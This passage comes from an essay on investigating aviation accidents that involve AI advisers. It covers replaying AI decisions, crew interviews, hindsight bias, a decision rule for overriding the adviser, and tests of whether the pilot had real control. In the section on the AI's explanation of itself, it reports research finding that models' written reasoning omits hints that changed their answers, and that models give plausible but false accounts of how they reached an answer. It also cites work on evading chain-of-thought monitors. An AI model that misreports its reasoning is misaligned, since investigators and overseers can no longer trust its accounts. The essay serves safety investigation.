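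Changing one input at a time can miss the effects of combinations. A storm at A and a dry runway at B might change the recommendation only when they occur together. An adviser with 20 inputs has 190 possible pairs, so the pilot on the investigation team should suggest which ones to test. Some changes also produce impossible situations, such as a dry runway in heavy rain, and the model's response to these may reveal nothing about the accident.

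A replay shows what the AI would have recommended, but investigators would have to establish separately whether the recommendation was good and what the crew would have done with a different one.

### Where replay breaks down

Replay is harder if the adviser is a language model. These models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Saving the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of choices, helps but does not guarantee an identical result, because small differences in how a server processes requests can alter the calculation enough to change a word, which can change all the text after it.

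Investigators can then estimate how often each answer occurs. If the adviser recommends A in about 80% of runs, around 250 runs are enough to estimate the figure to within five percentage points. This result would also reveal a safety problem, because about one crew in five would get different advice in identical conditions. But investigators would still need a record of the original output to show that the adviser recommended A on the day of the accident, because the replay cannot establish that.

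Many companies use language models that run on another company's servers. The provider may update or withdraw the model, and the customer may not know that it changed. An airline could require the provider by contract to keep every version for as long as an investigation might need it. Without such a contract, investigators might be able to test only a later version, which might lack the original fault or have new ones.

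The log may also lack some of the inputs needed to replay an AI's answer. A language model's answer depends on its standing instructions, the earlier conversation and any documents that the software retrieved for it. If the log contains only the captain's last question, a replay omits most of what shaped the answer. A weather service queried during a replay will return current weather, so the log must store the service's original response as well as the request.

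An adviser may consist of several AI systems, such as one that interprets the weather, one that plans routes and one that writes the recommendation. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that no single log then captures the whole decision. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) suggests asking before deployment whether the logs record each request to an outside AI component, what the component returned and which version was used. An airline could ask its supplier this before buying an adviser.

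### The AI's explanation of itself

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* describes Kirwan's hope for a "living black box" that would supply an annotated timeline of an incident and the thinking behind the AI's decisions. An assistant with a good log could probably produce the timeline, but it is much less certain that its explanation would describe how it actually reached its recommendation.

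A language model's written reasoning can leave out what changed its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%.

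A model's explanation can also be plausible but wrong. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced a model's internal activity as it added two numbers. The model combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

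Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to solve the problem. A model that can take a hint in a single step doesn't need to write anything about it, but one that must work through fuel, weather and runway data may have to do so in text. So investigators should preserve any reasoning the adviser wrote before making its recommendation, and give it more weight than an explanation it generated later.

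These studies used models that are now old, and the percentages may differ for newer ones. Investigators would need results for the adviser's model or a similar one.

An explanation might also omit a problem the AI ran into. Suppose the adviser in a cockpit requested the latest radar picture, received an error message and recommended A anyway. An explanation that discussed only runway length and fuel could be accurate in every sentence and still leave out the cause of the accident. A log of failed requests would show that the radar request had failed.

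The HAIKU diversion assistant is not a language model, and systems like it usually need extra software to produce explanations. One method EASA mentions is local approximation, which fits a simpler model to the AI's behaviour in cases close to the one in question. The simpler model is easier to understand because it leaves out some factors, possibly including the one that mattered.

An explanation the crew saw before choosing is important evidence whether or not it was accurate. If the screen showed "no significant weather" for option A, that helps explain why a captain might have discounted a faint radar return. Investigators should keep the explanation with the other records of what the crew saw.

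An explanation that the AI generates after the accident is useful mainly as a source of ideas to test. If the adviser's explanation is that it rejected B because of the wet runway, investigators can replay the decision with a dry runway and see whether the recommendation changes. They should also word their questions carefully, because a language model asked why it ignored the storm may well invent a reason, even if it never received data about the storm. The final report should not present such an answer as the reason for the recommendation unless a replay or the log supports it.

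### Interviewing the crew

A captain can tell investigators things that no log contains, such as what they expected to happen and how far they trusted the adviser. But memories fade and change with retelling, as Young points out, and the captain now knows how the flight ended. Winfield and colleagues recommend that investigators check any conclusion about causes drawn from a witness against physical evidence where possible.

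Investigators should interview each pilot separately, as soon as the pilot is fit to talk. They should read the log first, as the volunteers in the exoskeleton trial wished they had done, but not show it to the pilot yet. A pilot who has just seen that the recommendation appeared at 14:02:10 may sincerely "remember" reading it then, and the investigator would lose the chance to learn what the pilot recalled independently.

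The interview should begin with a free account. In the cognitive interview, which the psychologists Ronald Fisher and Edward Geiselman developed, the interviewer asks the witness to picture the scene again and report everything that comes to mind. The interviewer doesn't interrupt, and asks specific questions afterwards.

Those questions should be about what the captain noticed, expected and did. Asking "What was on the radar when the recommendation appeared?" invites a description. Asking "Why did you ignore the adviser?" presumes that the captain ignored it and was wrong to do so, which encourages a defence. People often don't know exactly why they made a quick decision but, like the language models in Anthropic's experiments, may still produce a reason if pressed.

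Useful questions for the diversion event might include:

- What did you expect to find at A, and at B?
- What did you think the adviser knew about the weather?
- How had it performed on your earlier flights?
- Was there anything you wanted to check but had no time for?

The investigator should show the pilot the log and discuss any differences only after recording the pilot's own account, and should keep both versions. A difference does not prove that the pilot is wrong or lying. For example, the pilot may say that the recommendation appeared after the turn to B, while the log shows that the software displayed it four seconds before the turn. The pilot may not have looked at the screen until later. In that case both accounts are right, and the investigators have learned that the display failed to attract the pilot's attention in time.

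A log may also mislead by recording that the captain "rejected" the advice when the captain had only pressed a button to clear the screen. Like the pedal data from Katy, it shows the physical action but not the intention behind it.

### What an honest answer can cost

As Kirwan warned, pilots could harm their case in court by admitting that they took the AI's advice seriously before rejecting it. Crews are supposed to consider the advice and then use their own judgement, but a prosecutor could present the admission as proof that the pilot knew of a safer option and deliberately rejected it. In the EU, staff who report an event can lose their legal protection if they seriously disregarded an obvious risk, and the admission could help to show that the pilot was aware of one.

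A less careful captain might be in a better position than one who weighed both sides and so has more to admit. Someone who never looked at the AI's recommendation can truthfully say they didn't notice it, which sounds more like an honest mistake. The same applies when the captain followed the AI. A captain who noticed the radar return and trusted the adviser anyway has more to explain than one who never saw it.

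If staff report less as a result, logs can replace only part of the lost information. An airline could still count how often crews overrode the adviser, but it would not know whether they had seen a storm, distrusted the software or misread the screen. It would need those reasons to decide whether to improve the weather data, the training or the display.

To deal with a similar problem, NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration set up the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which gives pilots who report their mistakes immunity from prosecution, with a few exceptions. Kirwan suggests that such systems will need new categories for events involving AI. The reporting form could also include a question about what the pilot noticed about the AI's advice, and a note that considering the advice and then rejecting it is a normal part of the job.

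The crew's conversation with the adviser needs protection as well. If the captain asks aloud, "Are you sure about the weather at A?", the cockpit voice recorder captures the question, and strict rules limit access to the recording. The adviser's log may hold the same words as text, but it is unclear whether those rules would cover the log. The log may also go to the developer, since EASA expects developers to analyse data from daily operations for signs that their systems are behaving unexpectedly. After an accident, the developer could then have both a transcript of the captain's doubts and a financial interest in blaming the captain.

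Regulators could treat anything a crew says or types to an AI as a cockpit conversation and limit who can request it, as EASA already does for some cockpit voice recordings. When an airline copies a recording to check its quality, EASA allows only the airline's accountable manager and safety manager to request the file. Developers could still receive the AI's inputs and outputs with the crew's words removed, and the safety investigator would hold the complete version.

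## How to judge the choice to follow or override

Investigators judging the captain's choice in the diversion event know how the flight ended, but the captain had to choose without knowing. Experiments show that knowing the outcome changes how people judge a decision, often even when they try to set it aside. Investigators should therefore assess the choice using only what the captain could have known at the time, and finish that assessment before they consider how the flight ended.

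### How the ending distorts judgement

Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem more foreseeable than it was. Outcome bias makes a decision seem worse because it turned out badly, even if the person judging it knows exactly how likely a bad outcome was. An investigator could accept that windshear at A was unlikely and still think less of the captain who flew into it.

The classic experiments on hindsight bias date from 1975. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper, describes giving Israeli students a short account of a real event, such as an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas in Nepal, with four possible endings. Some students did not learn the ending, while others read that one of the four had happened, which was usually false. All of them then estimated how likely each ending had been. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an ending a higher probability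 if they believed it had happened, and the difference averaged 10.8 percentage points. Students who did not learn the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance, compared with 57% among those told it had happened.

Telling students to ignore the ending barely helped. The average effect was still 9.2 points when Fischhoff asked a new group to answer as if they did not know the ending, and 8.7 points when he asked another group to guess what uninformed students had answered. An investigator trying to work out what the captain should have expected faces much the same task.

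The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed the British had won gave more weight to a sentence about British officers learning caution from their defeats. After a windshear accident at A, a faint radar return is likely to stand out in the same way.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. The successful study had 890 participants and found a moderate effect. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and only a small effect when they pooled all their comparisons.

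Experiments with professionals and realistic cases are more relevant to accident investigation, and they mostly show large effects. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (Plaum, Visser and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 191 Dutch emergency doctors and general practitioners read descriptions of patients and the care they received. Each description had a good ending, a bad ending or none, assigned at random. In a case of abdominal pain, doctors who read no ending put the chance of a bad outcome at 15%, while those who read a bad ending put it at 32%. The share who called the care adequate was 84% with no ending, 88% with a good one and 44% with a bad one.

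Hindsight may explain part of that drop, because the doctors also thought the bad outcome had been more likely. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, ruled out this explanation by stating the odds. Twenty students read about a physician who went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients but relieves pain and adds five years of life. They rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died.

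Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated this experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. Ratings of decisions by the physician or the patient averaged 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Most participants thought the outcome should count, but the 44 who thought it should not also gave higher ratings after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96).

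Expertise does not seem to remove the problem. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, took 21 cases in which anaesthesia had injured a patient, wrote a second version of each that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent, and asked 112 anaesthesiologists to judge the care. Ratings of "appropriate" fell by 31 percentage points when the injury was changed from temporary to permanent, and rose by 28 points when it was changed from permanent to temporary. Years of experience made no difference in the study by Plaum and colleagues. MacLean and Dror (2023), in *Measuring base-rate bias error in workplace safety investigators*, found that professional investigators were even more likely than students to attribute accidents to a person rather than the situation, though they believed they were objective.

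The size of the effect depends on the case. Plaum and colleagues found no effect in a headache case where the care was excellent. In a chest-pain case with poor care, a good ending raised the share of "adequate" ratings from 8% to 24%. An airline reviewing overrides that ended safely may therefore judge some captains too generously.

### A procedure

The following procedure is a proposal, and no investigation authority has adopted it.

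1. Fix what the person knew and when. The investigators draw up a timeline of what the crew could see and hear up to the moment of choice, and leave out anything that came to light later.
2. List the options open in the time available.
3. Estimate how often the AI is right in such situations.
4. Weigh the person's contrary evidence, such as the radar return near A.
5. Compare the expected harm of following with that of overriding.
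6. Ask whether the person's peers would have split between the two.
7. Only then look at the outcome.

The procedure applies only if there was a choice to judge, which is still unclear in the Katy crash.

The list of options should include ways to get more information. The captain could perhaps have asked a controller about the weather at A, if an answer was likely within 90 seconds. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad outcome draws attention to arguments that the person deciding should have sought more information, although these arguments are just as valid after a good outcome. An investigator who writes that the captain should have asked must be willing to make the same criticism of a captain who didn't ask and landed safely.

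For the third step, engineers could run the adviser on archived data from bad-weather diversions and compare each recommendation with the conditions that developed at both airports. This would show how often the adviser was right, regardless of where the crews went. The diversions should resemble the one the captain faced, because an adviser that is right 99% of the time overall might do much worse when storms are moving quickly.

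### The decision rule

The decision theorist Ward Edwards, whom Baron and Hershey quote, described a decision as a bet that should be judged on "the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome". The fifth step applies this idea.

Let p be the probability that the AI is right, given all the evidence the person had. In the diversion event, "right" means that A really is the safer airport. A captain who follows the adviser does harm only if it is wrong, so the expected harm of following is (1 − p) × the harm of following bad advice. A captain who overrides does harm only if the adviser is right, so the expected harm of overriding is p × the harm of rejecting good advice. The captain should therefore override if:

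(1 − p) × harm of following bad advice > p × harm of rejecting good advice

Each harm is an average over all possible outcomes, measured against going to the other airport. Suppose that flying into a storm at A when B was safer has a harm of 10, and that going to B's short, wet runway when A was safer has a harm of 2. The units don't matter, because only the ratio affects the choice.

Imagine 1,000 diversions in which the adviser recommends A and is right 95% of the time, or in 950 cases. Suppose a faint radar return appears near A in 10% of the cases where the adviser is right and 60% of those where it is wrong. That gives 95 cases with a return where the adviser is right and 30 where it is wrong. A captain who sees a return is in one of these 125 cases, and the adviser is right in 95 of them, so p = 95/125 = 0.76.

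The expected harm of following is 0.24 × 10 = 2.4, and that of overriding is 0.76 × 2 = 1.52. Overriding is the better choice, even though it rejects good advice 76 times in 100. An airline that reviewed these overrides would find most of them unnecessary and might wrongly conclude that its captains were too suspicious of the adviser, when they were accepting many small harms to avoid a few large ones.

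Small changes to the assumptions can reverse the answer:

| Situation | p | Harm of following | Harm of overriding | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right 95% of the time, radar return seen | 0.76 | 2.40 | 1.52 | Override |
| The same, but no radar return | 0.98 | 0.23 | 1.95 | Follow |
| AI right 99% of the time, radar return seen | 0.94 | 0.57 | 1.89 | Follow |
| AI right 95% of the time, radar return seen, harm of rejecting good advice is 4 | 0.76 | 2.40 | 3.04 | Follow |

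*Behind Human Error* asked how much evidence that a machine is wrong would justify following your own judgment. Under the rule, with harms of 10 and 2, the captain should override whenever p is below 10/12, or about 0.83, which is odds of 5 to 1 that the adviser is right. For an adviser that is right 95% of the time, the odds start at 19 to 1. To lower them to 5 to 1, the contrary evidence has to be at least 3.8 times as common when the adviser is wrong as when it is right. The radar return is six times as common, so it justifies overriding. If the adviser were right 99% of the time, the evidence would have to be about 20 times as common.

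The radar return is strong evidence against the adviser's choice of A only if the adviser had not already taken the storm into account. If it had the same radar picture and still chose A, the return would be a much weaker reason to doubt it. The captain couldn't tell from the display whether the adviser had accounted for the storm. Investigators may find out from a replay, but they should not credit the captain with knowing it, so a fair assessment would cover both possibilities.

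### Three possible findings

A single calculation looks more precise than it is. Investigators should repeat it across the range of values that the evidence supports, and then report one of three findings:

- The person took the better option. The option they chose has the lower expected harm throughout the range.
- The person did not take the better option. The other option has the lower expected harm throughout.
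- The evidence did not separate the options. The answer changes within the range.

Suppose engineers found only 100 comparable diversions, and the adviser was right in 95 of them. Its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. With the other figures unchanged, following is better than overriding only if that rate is above about 96.8%. This threshold is inside the range, so the evidence does not show which choice was better. If the adviser had been right in 950 of 1,000 cases, the range would narrow to about 93.5% to 96.2%, and overriding would be better throughout it.

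Judged on that larger record, B was the better option in both versions of the diversion event, because both captains had the same evidence. The captain in version two flew to B and ran off the runway, while the captain in version one followed the adviser to A. An investigator who would fault one captain for following the adviser and the other for overriding it recreates the double bind.

If the evidence did not favor either airport, the captain's choice explains little about the accident, because an equally careful captain could have chosen the other one. Investigators must then ask why the captain had so little to go on. For example, they could ask why the display did not show whether the adviser knew about the storm, and why the crew had only 90 seconds.

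Investigators may be tempted to use this finding to avoid an awkward conclusion about a colleague or a powerful company. Publishing the ranges would let readers check whether the evidence really was that uncertain.

A report can find that the captain did not take the better option without finding that the captain was negligent. Young recommends that reports describe decisions in neutral, factual terms, because outsiders read words such as "error" and "violation" as judgements. A report could state that the captain followed the recommendation, and that diverting to B had a lower expected harm on the information available.

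### What other pilots would have done

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture*, Kirwan observes that a choice that looks obviously wrong after a crash may be one that many other pilots would have made. An assessor can check for this with the substitution test, which Johnston, a human-factors specialist and training captain at Aer Lingus, proposed in 1995. The assessor imagines replacing the person with a colleague who does the same work and has similar qualifications and experience, then asks whether the colleague would have acted differently given how events appeared at the time.

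Several safety organisations now use versions of this test. NHS England's *Being fair tool* is for the rare cases in which an investigation of harm to a patient raises concerns about a member of staff. Assessors first ask whether peers would have acted the same way in similar circumstances. If so, the investigation normally continues to look at the wider system rather than the person. If not, or if nobody is sure, the assessors ask about the person's training, background and supervision, then check whether any protocol applied and whether it was workable. The *Decision making chart* from Traficom, the Finnish transport regulator, includes a similar comparison of a person's training and experience with those of their peers.

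However, an assessor who knows the outcome may not be able to apply the test fairly. When the operation succeeded, participants in the study by Aiyer and colleagues were more likely to think that most people would have chosen it (4.04 on a five-point scale) than when it failed (3.78). This analysis was exploratory and the difference is small, but Fischhoff's students similarly struggled to guess what people who didn't know the outcome thought.

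Investigators could instead test how real peers choose. They could put 20 captains in a simulator with the same recommendation, radar picture and 90 seconds to decide, and stop the simulation before the landing. If 11 followed the adviser and 9 overrode it, the true share of captains who would follow it could be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters. Even that wide range would be enough to show that neither choice was unusual.

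Comparing the captain with peers shows whether the choice was typical, not whether it was the better option. If the calculation favoured overriding but 19 of the 20 captains followed the adviser, the captain in the accident behaved normally, and the training or display probably needs to change. The captains may all share the same automation bias. If almost no peer would make the captain's choice, investigators should look for what set this captain apart, such as knowledge the others didn't have or a lack of training.

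### Withholding the ending from assessors

Forensic scientists have a similar problem, because an analyst who knows that a suspect has confessed may see a closer match between two fingerprints. *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* describes the most obvious remedy, masking, which means withholding information that could bias people. But analysts need some potentially biasing information, such as the suspect's fingerprints. Linear sequential unmasking is a method in which they examine and document the print from the crime scene before they see the suspect's. Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022), in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, offer a tool for applying an expanded version of the method to casework.

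If analysts change their minds after seeing more information, they record the change. The record lets others see where bias might have entered, though it does not prevent bias.

The lead investigator of an air accident has probably seen the wreckage on the first day and so can't work this way, but someone else can judge the captain's choice. The panel described here is a proposal that nobody appears to have tried in an accident investigation.

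A case manager who takes no part in the judgement would prepare a file that stops at the moment of choice. The panel would be perhaps 15 pilots who fly the same type of aircraft for other airlines. Each would rate two versions of the event, one where the captain follows the adviser and one where the captain overrides it, without knowing which happened or how the flight ended. Half would read the follow version first, in case the order affects their ratings.

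Baron and Hershey's scale would suit this task because it compares a decision with its opposite. A panel member who rates following at 2 should rate overriding at about −2. Two ratings near zero would mean that the evidence did not favor either option. If someone rates both choices as incorrect, the case manager should ask what else the captain could have done. Either the panel member has forgotten that the captain had to land somewhere, or they have thought of an option that the investigators missed.

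The main practical difficulty is that the pilots on the panel may recognise the accident from the news. Changing the airports, the airline and the date would help disguise a minor accident, but probably not a famous crash. The case manager should ask panel members afterwards whether they recognised the event, and set aside the ratings of those who did. Even a pilot who doesn't recognise it may assume that something went wrong, since someone is investigating. The case manager could therefore mix in several diversions that ended safely. The airline's safety department may already have some on file.

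The case manager knows the outcome, which could affect which evidence they select. The file might include an enlarged picture of the radar return in version one, where it seems vital in retrospect, but mention it in only half a sentence in version two. The panel should see full recordings of the displays where they exist, with nothing highlighted. The pilots' union, the airline and the developer could also check the file before the panel sees it.

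Investigators should consider the outcome only after the panel has submitted its ratings and they have written down their own finding. Baron and Hershey identify two legitimate uses for it. It can provide clues about what the decision-maker knew, if other evidence is missing. For example, the severity of the storm might prompt investigators to check whether the captain's radar really showed only a faint return. The outcome can also improve estimates for similar decisions in future. One more failure by the adviser should slightly lower its estimated reliability, and the new estimate may matter to the next crew, but this crew did not have it. If the investigators change their finding at this stage, they should record what new evidence justified the change.

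### Can anyone know the probabilities?

Engineers could estimate the figures in the rule from past cases, although critics could object that they are guesses. Fischhoff wrote that there is no unequivocal way to assign a probability to a unique event such as the war in Nepal, but engineers can estimate an adviser's reliability from its record if it has made thousands of recommendations. They could also use archived radar images to estimate how often faint returns near airports later prove safe or dangerous.

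When data are scarce, investigators can work backwards from the break-even point. They need to know only whether the radar return is more than 3.8 times as common when the adviser is wrong as when it is right. Experienced pilots may be able to agree on that without agreeing that the ratio is exactly six. If the pilots can't agree, the investigators should report that the evidence did not show which option was better.

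The harms are harder to quantify than the probabilities because they depend partly on values. Someone has to decide how many broken bones are as bad as one death, and an investigator who has just met the injured passengers may decide differently from one who has not. An authority could reduce this problem by fixing a scale for injuries in advance and using records of past windshear accidents and runway overruns to estimate the average harm of each kind of accident.

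### Crews do not calculate

Investigators would use the rule to assess whether the evidence favoured the choice, however the captain arrived at it. The captain need not have multiplied probabilities, which no captain does in 90 seconds. An experienced captain who felt uneasy about A may have given the radar return roughly the right weight.

The objection is stronger when the result goes against the captain. Investigators may take weeks to discover that overriding was slightly better, and it would be unfair to expect a captain to see that at once. The simulator test provides a check, because the 20 captains have the same 90 seconds. If they split nearly evenly, investigators should not give much weight to a small difference in expected harm. They should say that the captain's choice was one competent pilots make under this much pressure, and consider how the display could make the better option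 easier to recognise.

### Which reliability should count?

Suppose the airline told its captains that the adviser is right 99% of the time, but the true figure is 95%. With the illustrative harms, a captain who believed the airline and saw the radar return should follow the adviser, because the expected harm is 0.57 for following and 1.89 for overriding. With the true figure, the captain should override it, because the expected harm is 2.4 for following and 1.52 for overriding. A captain who followed the adviser into windshear therefore made the better choice given what the airline had told them.

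Investigators should therefore judge the person by how reliable that person had reason to believe the AI was. This also fits just culture's emphasis on training. The captain's own experience counts as well. If the AI adviser recommended a closed airport the week before, the captain had reason to trust it less than the manual suggested, particularly if the cause was still unknown.

Investigators should also repeat the calculation with the adviser's true accuracy. If the two results differ, a captain could reason well and still choose the more dangerous airport, and correcting the manual may do more for safety than retraining the captain. If the manual gave 95% but the adviser was right 99% of the time, a captain who overrode it made the better choice on the stated figure, though following it would have been safer on average.

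Many captains may not know how often the adviser is right, because the developer never published a figure or the airline left it out of the training. They would have to rely on their impression from a few dozen flights, which could fit an accuracy of 90% as easily as 99%. In that case the captain's evidence did not show whether following or overriding the adviser was the better choice, and investigators should ask why the airline put the adviser in the cockpit without telling crews how often it is wrong.

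## How to trace causes beyond the person's choice

After judging the captain's choice, investigators still need to explain why it led to an accident. Kirwan expects developers to claim that the human remained in charge. Investigators can test that claim by asking whether the captain could really have caught the AI's error. They can then look at the people and organisations that decided what the captain had to work with.

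### Four tests of control

No authority has adopted these proposed tests. Each concerns the specific error in the accident, not the person's general competence.

- **Time:** Could the person have noticed the error, checked it and acted before it was too late?
- **Information:** Did the person have usable evidence that the AI was wrong?
- **Authority:** Could the person reject or change the AI's output without asking permission or expecting punishment?
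- **Skill:** Did the person know how to recognise this kind of error and what to do instead?

If the answer to any of these four questions is no, the person was only nominally in charge. If all four answers are yes, the person could have caught the error, but investigators still need to find out why they didn't. Investigators can apply the same tests to the danger at B when the captain overrides the adviser and the aircraft overruns the runway there.

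The first two tests match a distinction in how *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) defines automation bias. The paper counts an error as automation bias only if the person had access to evidence against the machine, and it excludes errors caused by an unreasonable workload.

### Time

In 90 seconds, the captain could not have repeated a search that takes crews 12 to 15 minutes, and could have checked one or two facts at most. According to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, a sudden event can disrupt a pilot's thinking for about 20 seconds. If the captain lost those 20 seconds and spent another 15 reading the recommendation, 55 seconds were left to ask a controller about the weather at A, hear the answer and turn.

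In a simulator, pilots who tried the HAIKU assistant for startled pilots had little time to use its explanations. Even if the software could have explained something, investigators should therefore not assume that the crew knew it.

Jovchevski and colleagues apply their definition to Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used to list potential targets in Gaza. Analysts reportedly spent only a few seconds on some targets. The researchers argue that if the analysts had no time to verify the targets, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use of the system, not automation bias. Investigators who find that a crew had too little time should ask who designed the task that way.

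### Information

People can follow a machine even when they have good evidence that it is wrong. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, studied pilots' decisions about shutting down an engine in a flight simulator. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, although cockpit instruments contradicted it. Of these pilots, 75% followed the advice, while 25% of those using a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

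*Automation*, a report for NASA, describes a larger experiment by Skitka that measured the benefits and drawbacks of an automated aid. Eighty students performed simulated flying tasks in which they tracked a target, watched gauges and responded to points on a map. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the other instruments were always accurate.

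Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed only 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students followed an average of 3.92 of them, and only one student followed none. But students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 compared with 84 for the others. An airline could therefore be right to install an adviser even though it leads crews into errors they would not otherwise make.

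Simple overtrust does not explain these results well. The students followed the aid when accurate instruments contradicted it, but afterwards they estimated that its instructions were right only about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases. They rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10, sometimes with an AI's prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention. Compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better when the predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

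These figures describe the best and worst predictions, so they don't show whether the AI helped on average. But the AI did poorly on some cases that participants handled easily without it, and its misleading predictions led them to get those cases wrong. Highlighting the relevant data alongside the prediction made no significant difference. Participants could not reliably tell when the AI was wrong, so the researchers think they were not being lazy or consciously leaving the decision to it.

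So investigators can't assume that a person took in the evidence on their screen. Jovchevski and colleagues define weak automation bias as failing to consult available evidence that contradicts the machine, and strong automation bias as knowing about that evidence and following the machine anyway. The captain who saw the radar return and flew to A might fit the strong form, but not if they reasonably assumed that the adviser had the same radar picture. Investigators should find out what the captain believed before using either label.

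### Authority

Written rules usually make a pilot's authority clear. *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos* (Hayes and Skogstad, 2025) quotes the US rule that makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft's operation and the final authority over it. The paper also cites a senior pilot's complaint that airlines once hired pilots for their judgement but now evaluate them on compliance. If managers question every override, a captain may have less freedom in practice than the rule suggests.

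The software can also restrict what a person can change. Kirwan reports that crews using the HAIKU diversion assistant can alter the priority of its goals, but controllers using the tower assistant cannot adjust its parameters. A controller who thinks the tower assistant is wrong about one aircraft may have to reject its whole proposed sequence, with little time to work out another. Investigators should therefore record what the person could change, as well as whether there was a button to reject the advice.

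### Skill

EASA's *Conversation Aviation* (2026) ranks aircraft upset (an unintended state such as an excessive bank) as the highest-risk area for commercial air transport, and lists degraded manual flying skills among the strong influences on it. Choosing an airport under pressure is also a skill, and crews will get less practice at it if an adviser does most of the choosing.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) mentions that researchers have documented a loss of skill among endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies. In aviation, several of the ten safety and AI experts whom Hayes and Skogstad interviewed expect skills to become harder to develop and maintain. One pointed out that new pilots now learn by flying beside a captain, which they could not do if airlines put only one pilot on each flight.

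Controllers might save the tower assistant for busy periods to preserve their skills, but they would then rely on it most when they had the least time to check it.

Experience does not reliably protect people from following bad advice. Jovchevski and colleagues cite one study in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow wrong advice, and another in which experienced pilots were more likely to miss problems the automation had not flagged. Investigators should therefore look for relevant practice instead of counting flying hours. They could ask how many diversions the captain had recently planned without the adviser, and whether the captain had ever seen it make a mistake in training.

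In the HAIKU simulations, pilots usually noticed when the software was wrong, though nobody had taught them to recognise its faults. But they knew it was a prototype, and a crew that had received 500 good recommendations in a row might be less alert.

### When human correction makes things worse

In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in the medical journal JAMA that closer human oversight of AI, which investigators may be tempted to recommend after an accident, could make medical care worse. According to Medical Economics, they argue that once an AI is consistently better than people at a task, people who try to correct it will often replace right answers with wrong ones.

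A 2024 meta-analysis covered 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person made results significantly worse than the AI achieved alone. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. The review attributed this to loss of skill and to people's tendency to distrust algorithms, which appeared in about 75% of the studies on the subject.

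They also cited evidence that AI is already ahead on some tasks. For example, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 physicians who reviewed 302 of them. However, most of the evidence came from simulations. Two of the four authors also have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs the healthcare company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

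The argument is also weaker when some errors are much more harmful than others. In the 1,000 diversions from the decision rule, the adviser is right in 950 cases, and following bad advice does five times as much harm as rejecting good advice. Suppose captains override the adviser whenever they see a radar return near A.

| | Captains always follow | Captains override when they see a return |
|---|---|---|
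| Bad advice followed | 50 | 20 |
| Good advice rejected | 0 | 95 |
| Total wrong choices | 50 | 115 |
| Total harm | 50 × 10 = 500 | 20 × 10 + 95 × 2 = 390 |

The captains' overrides more than double the number of wrong choices but reduce the total harm by 22%. Anyone who measured only accuracy would conclude that the captains made the system worse, which would be right if the two kinds of error were equally harmful.

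A duty to oversee an AI should therefore specify which errors the person is supposed to catch. An airline can train captains to look for storms that the adviser cannot detect, and test whether they find them. A general duty to "monitor the adviser" is much harder to check. Morey and colleagues make a related criticism of Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which calls for human oversight but does not address how the AI affects the overseer's judgement. If tests show that captains can't distinguish good recommendations from bad ones, telling them to be more vigilant will mainly provide someone to blame. Investigators should recommend a different safeguard, such as better weather data.

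### The diversion event, step by step

The four tests may show that the captain lacked time or information, but not why. To find out, investigators can use a systems method such as CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), which Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed from her broader accident model, STAMP. In STAMP, accidents result from inadequate control, which can occur even when no component breaks. For example, a working thermostat can leave a room cold if it is beside a radiator, because it measures the warm air there.

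A controller, in this sense, is any person, organisation or machine that directs something and receives feedback about it. Investigators of the hard landing at A could apply CAST as follows:

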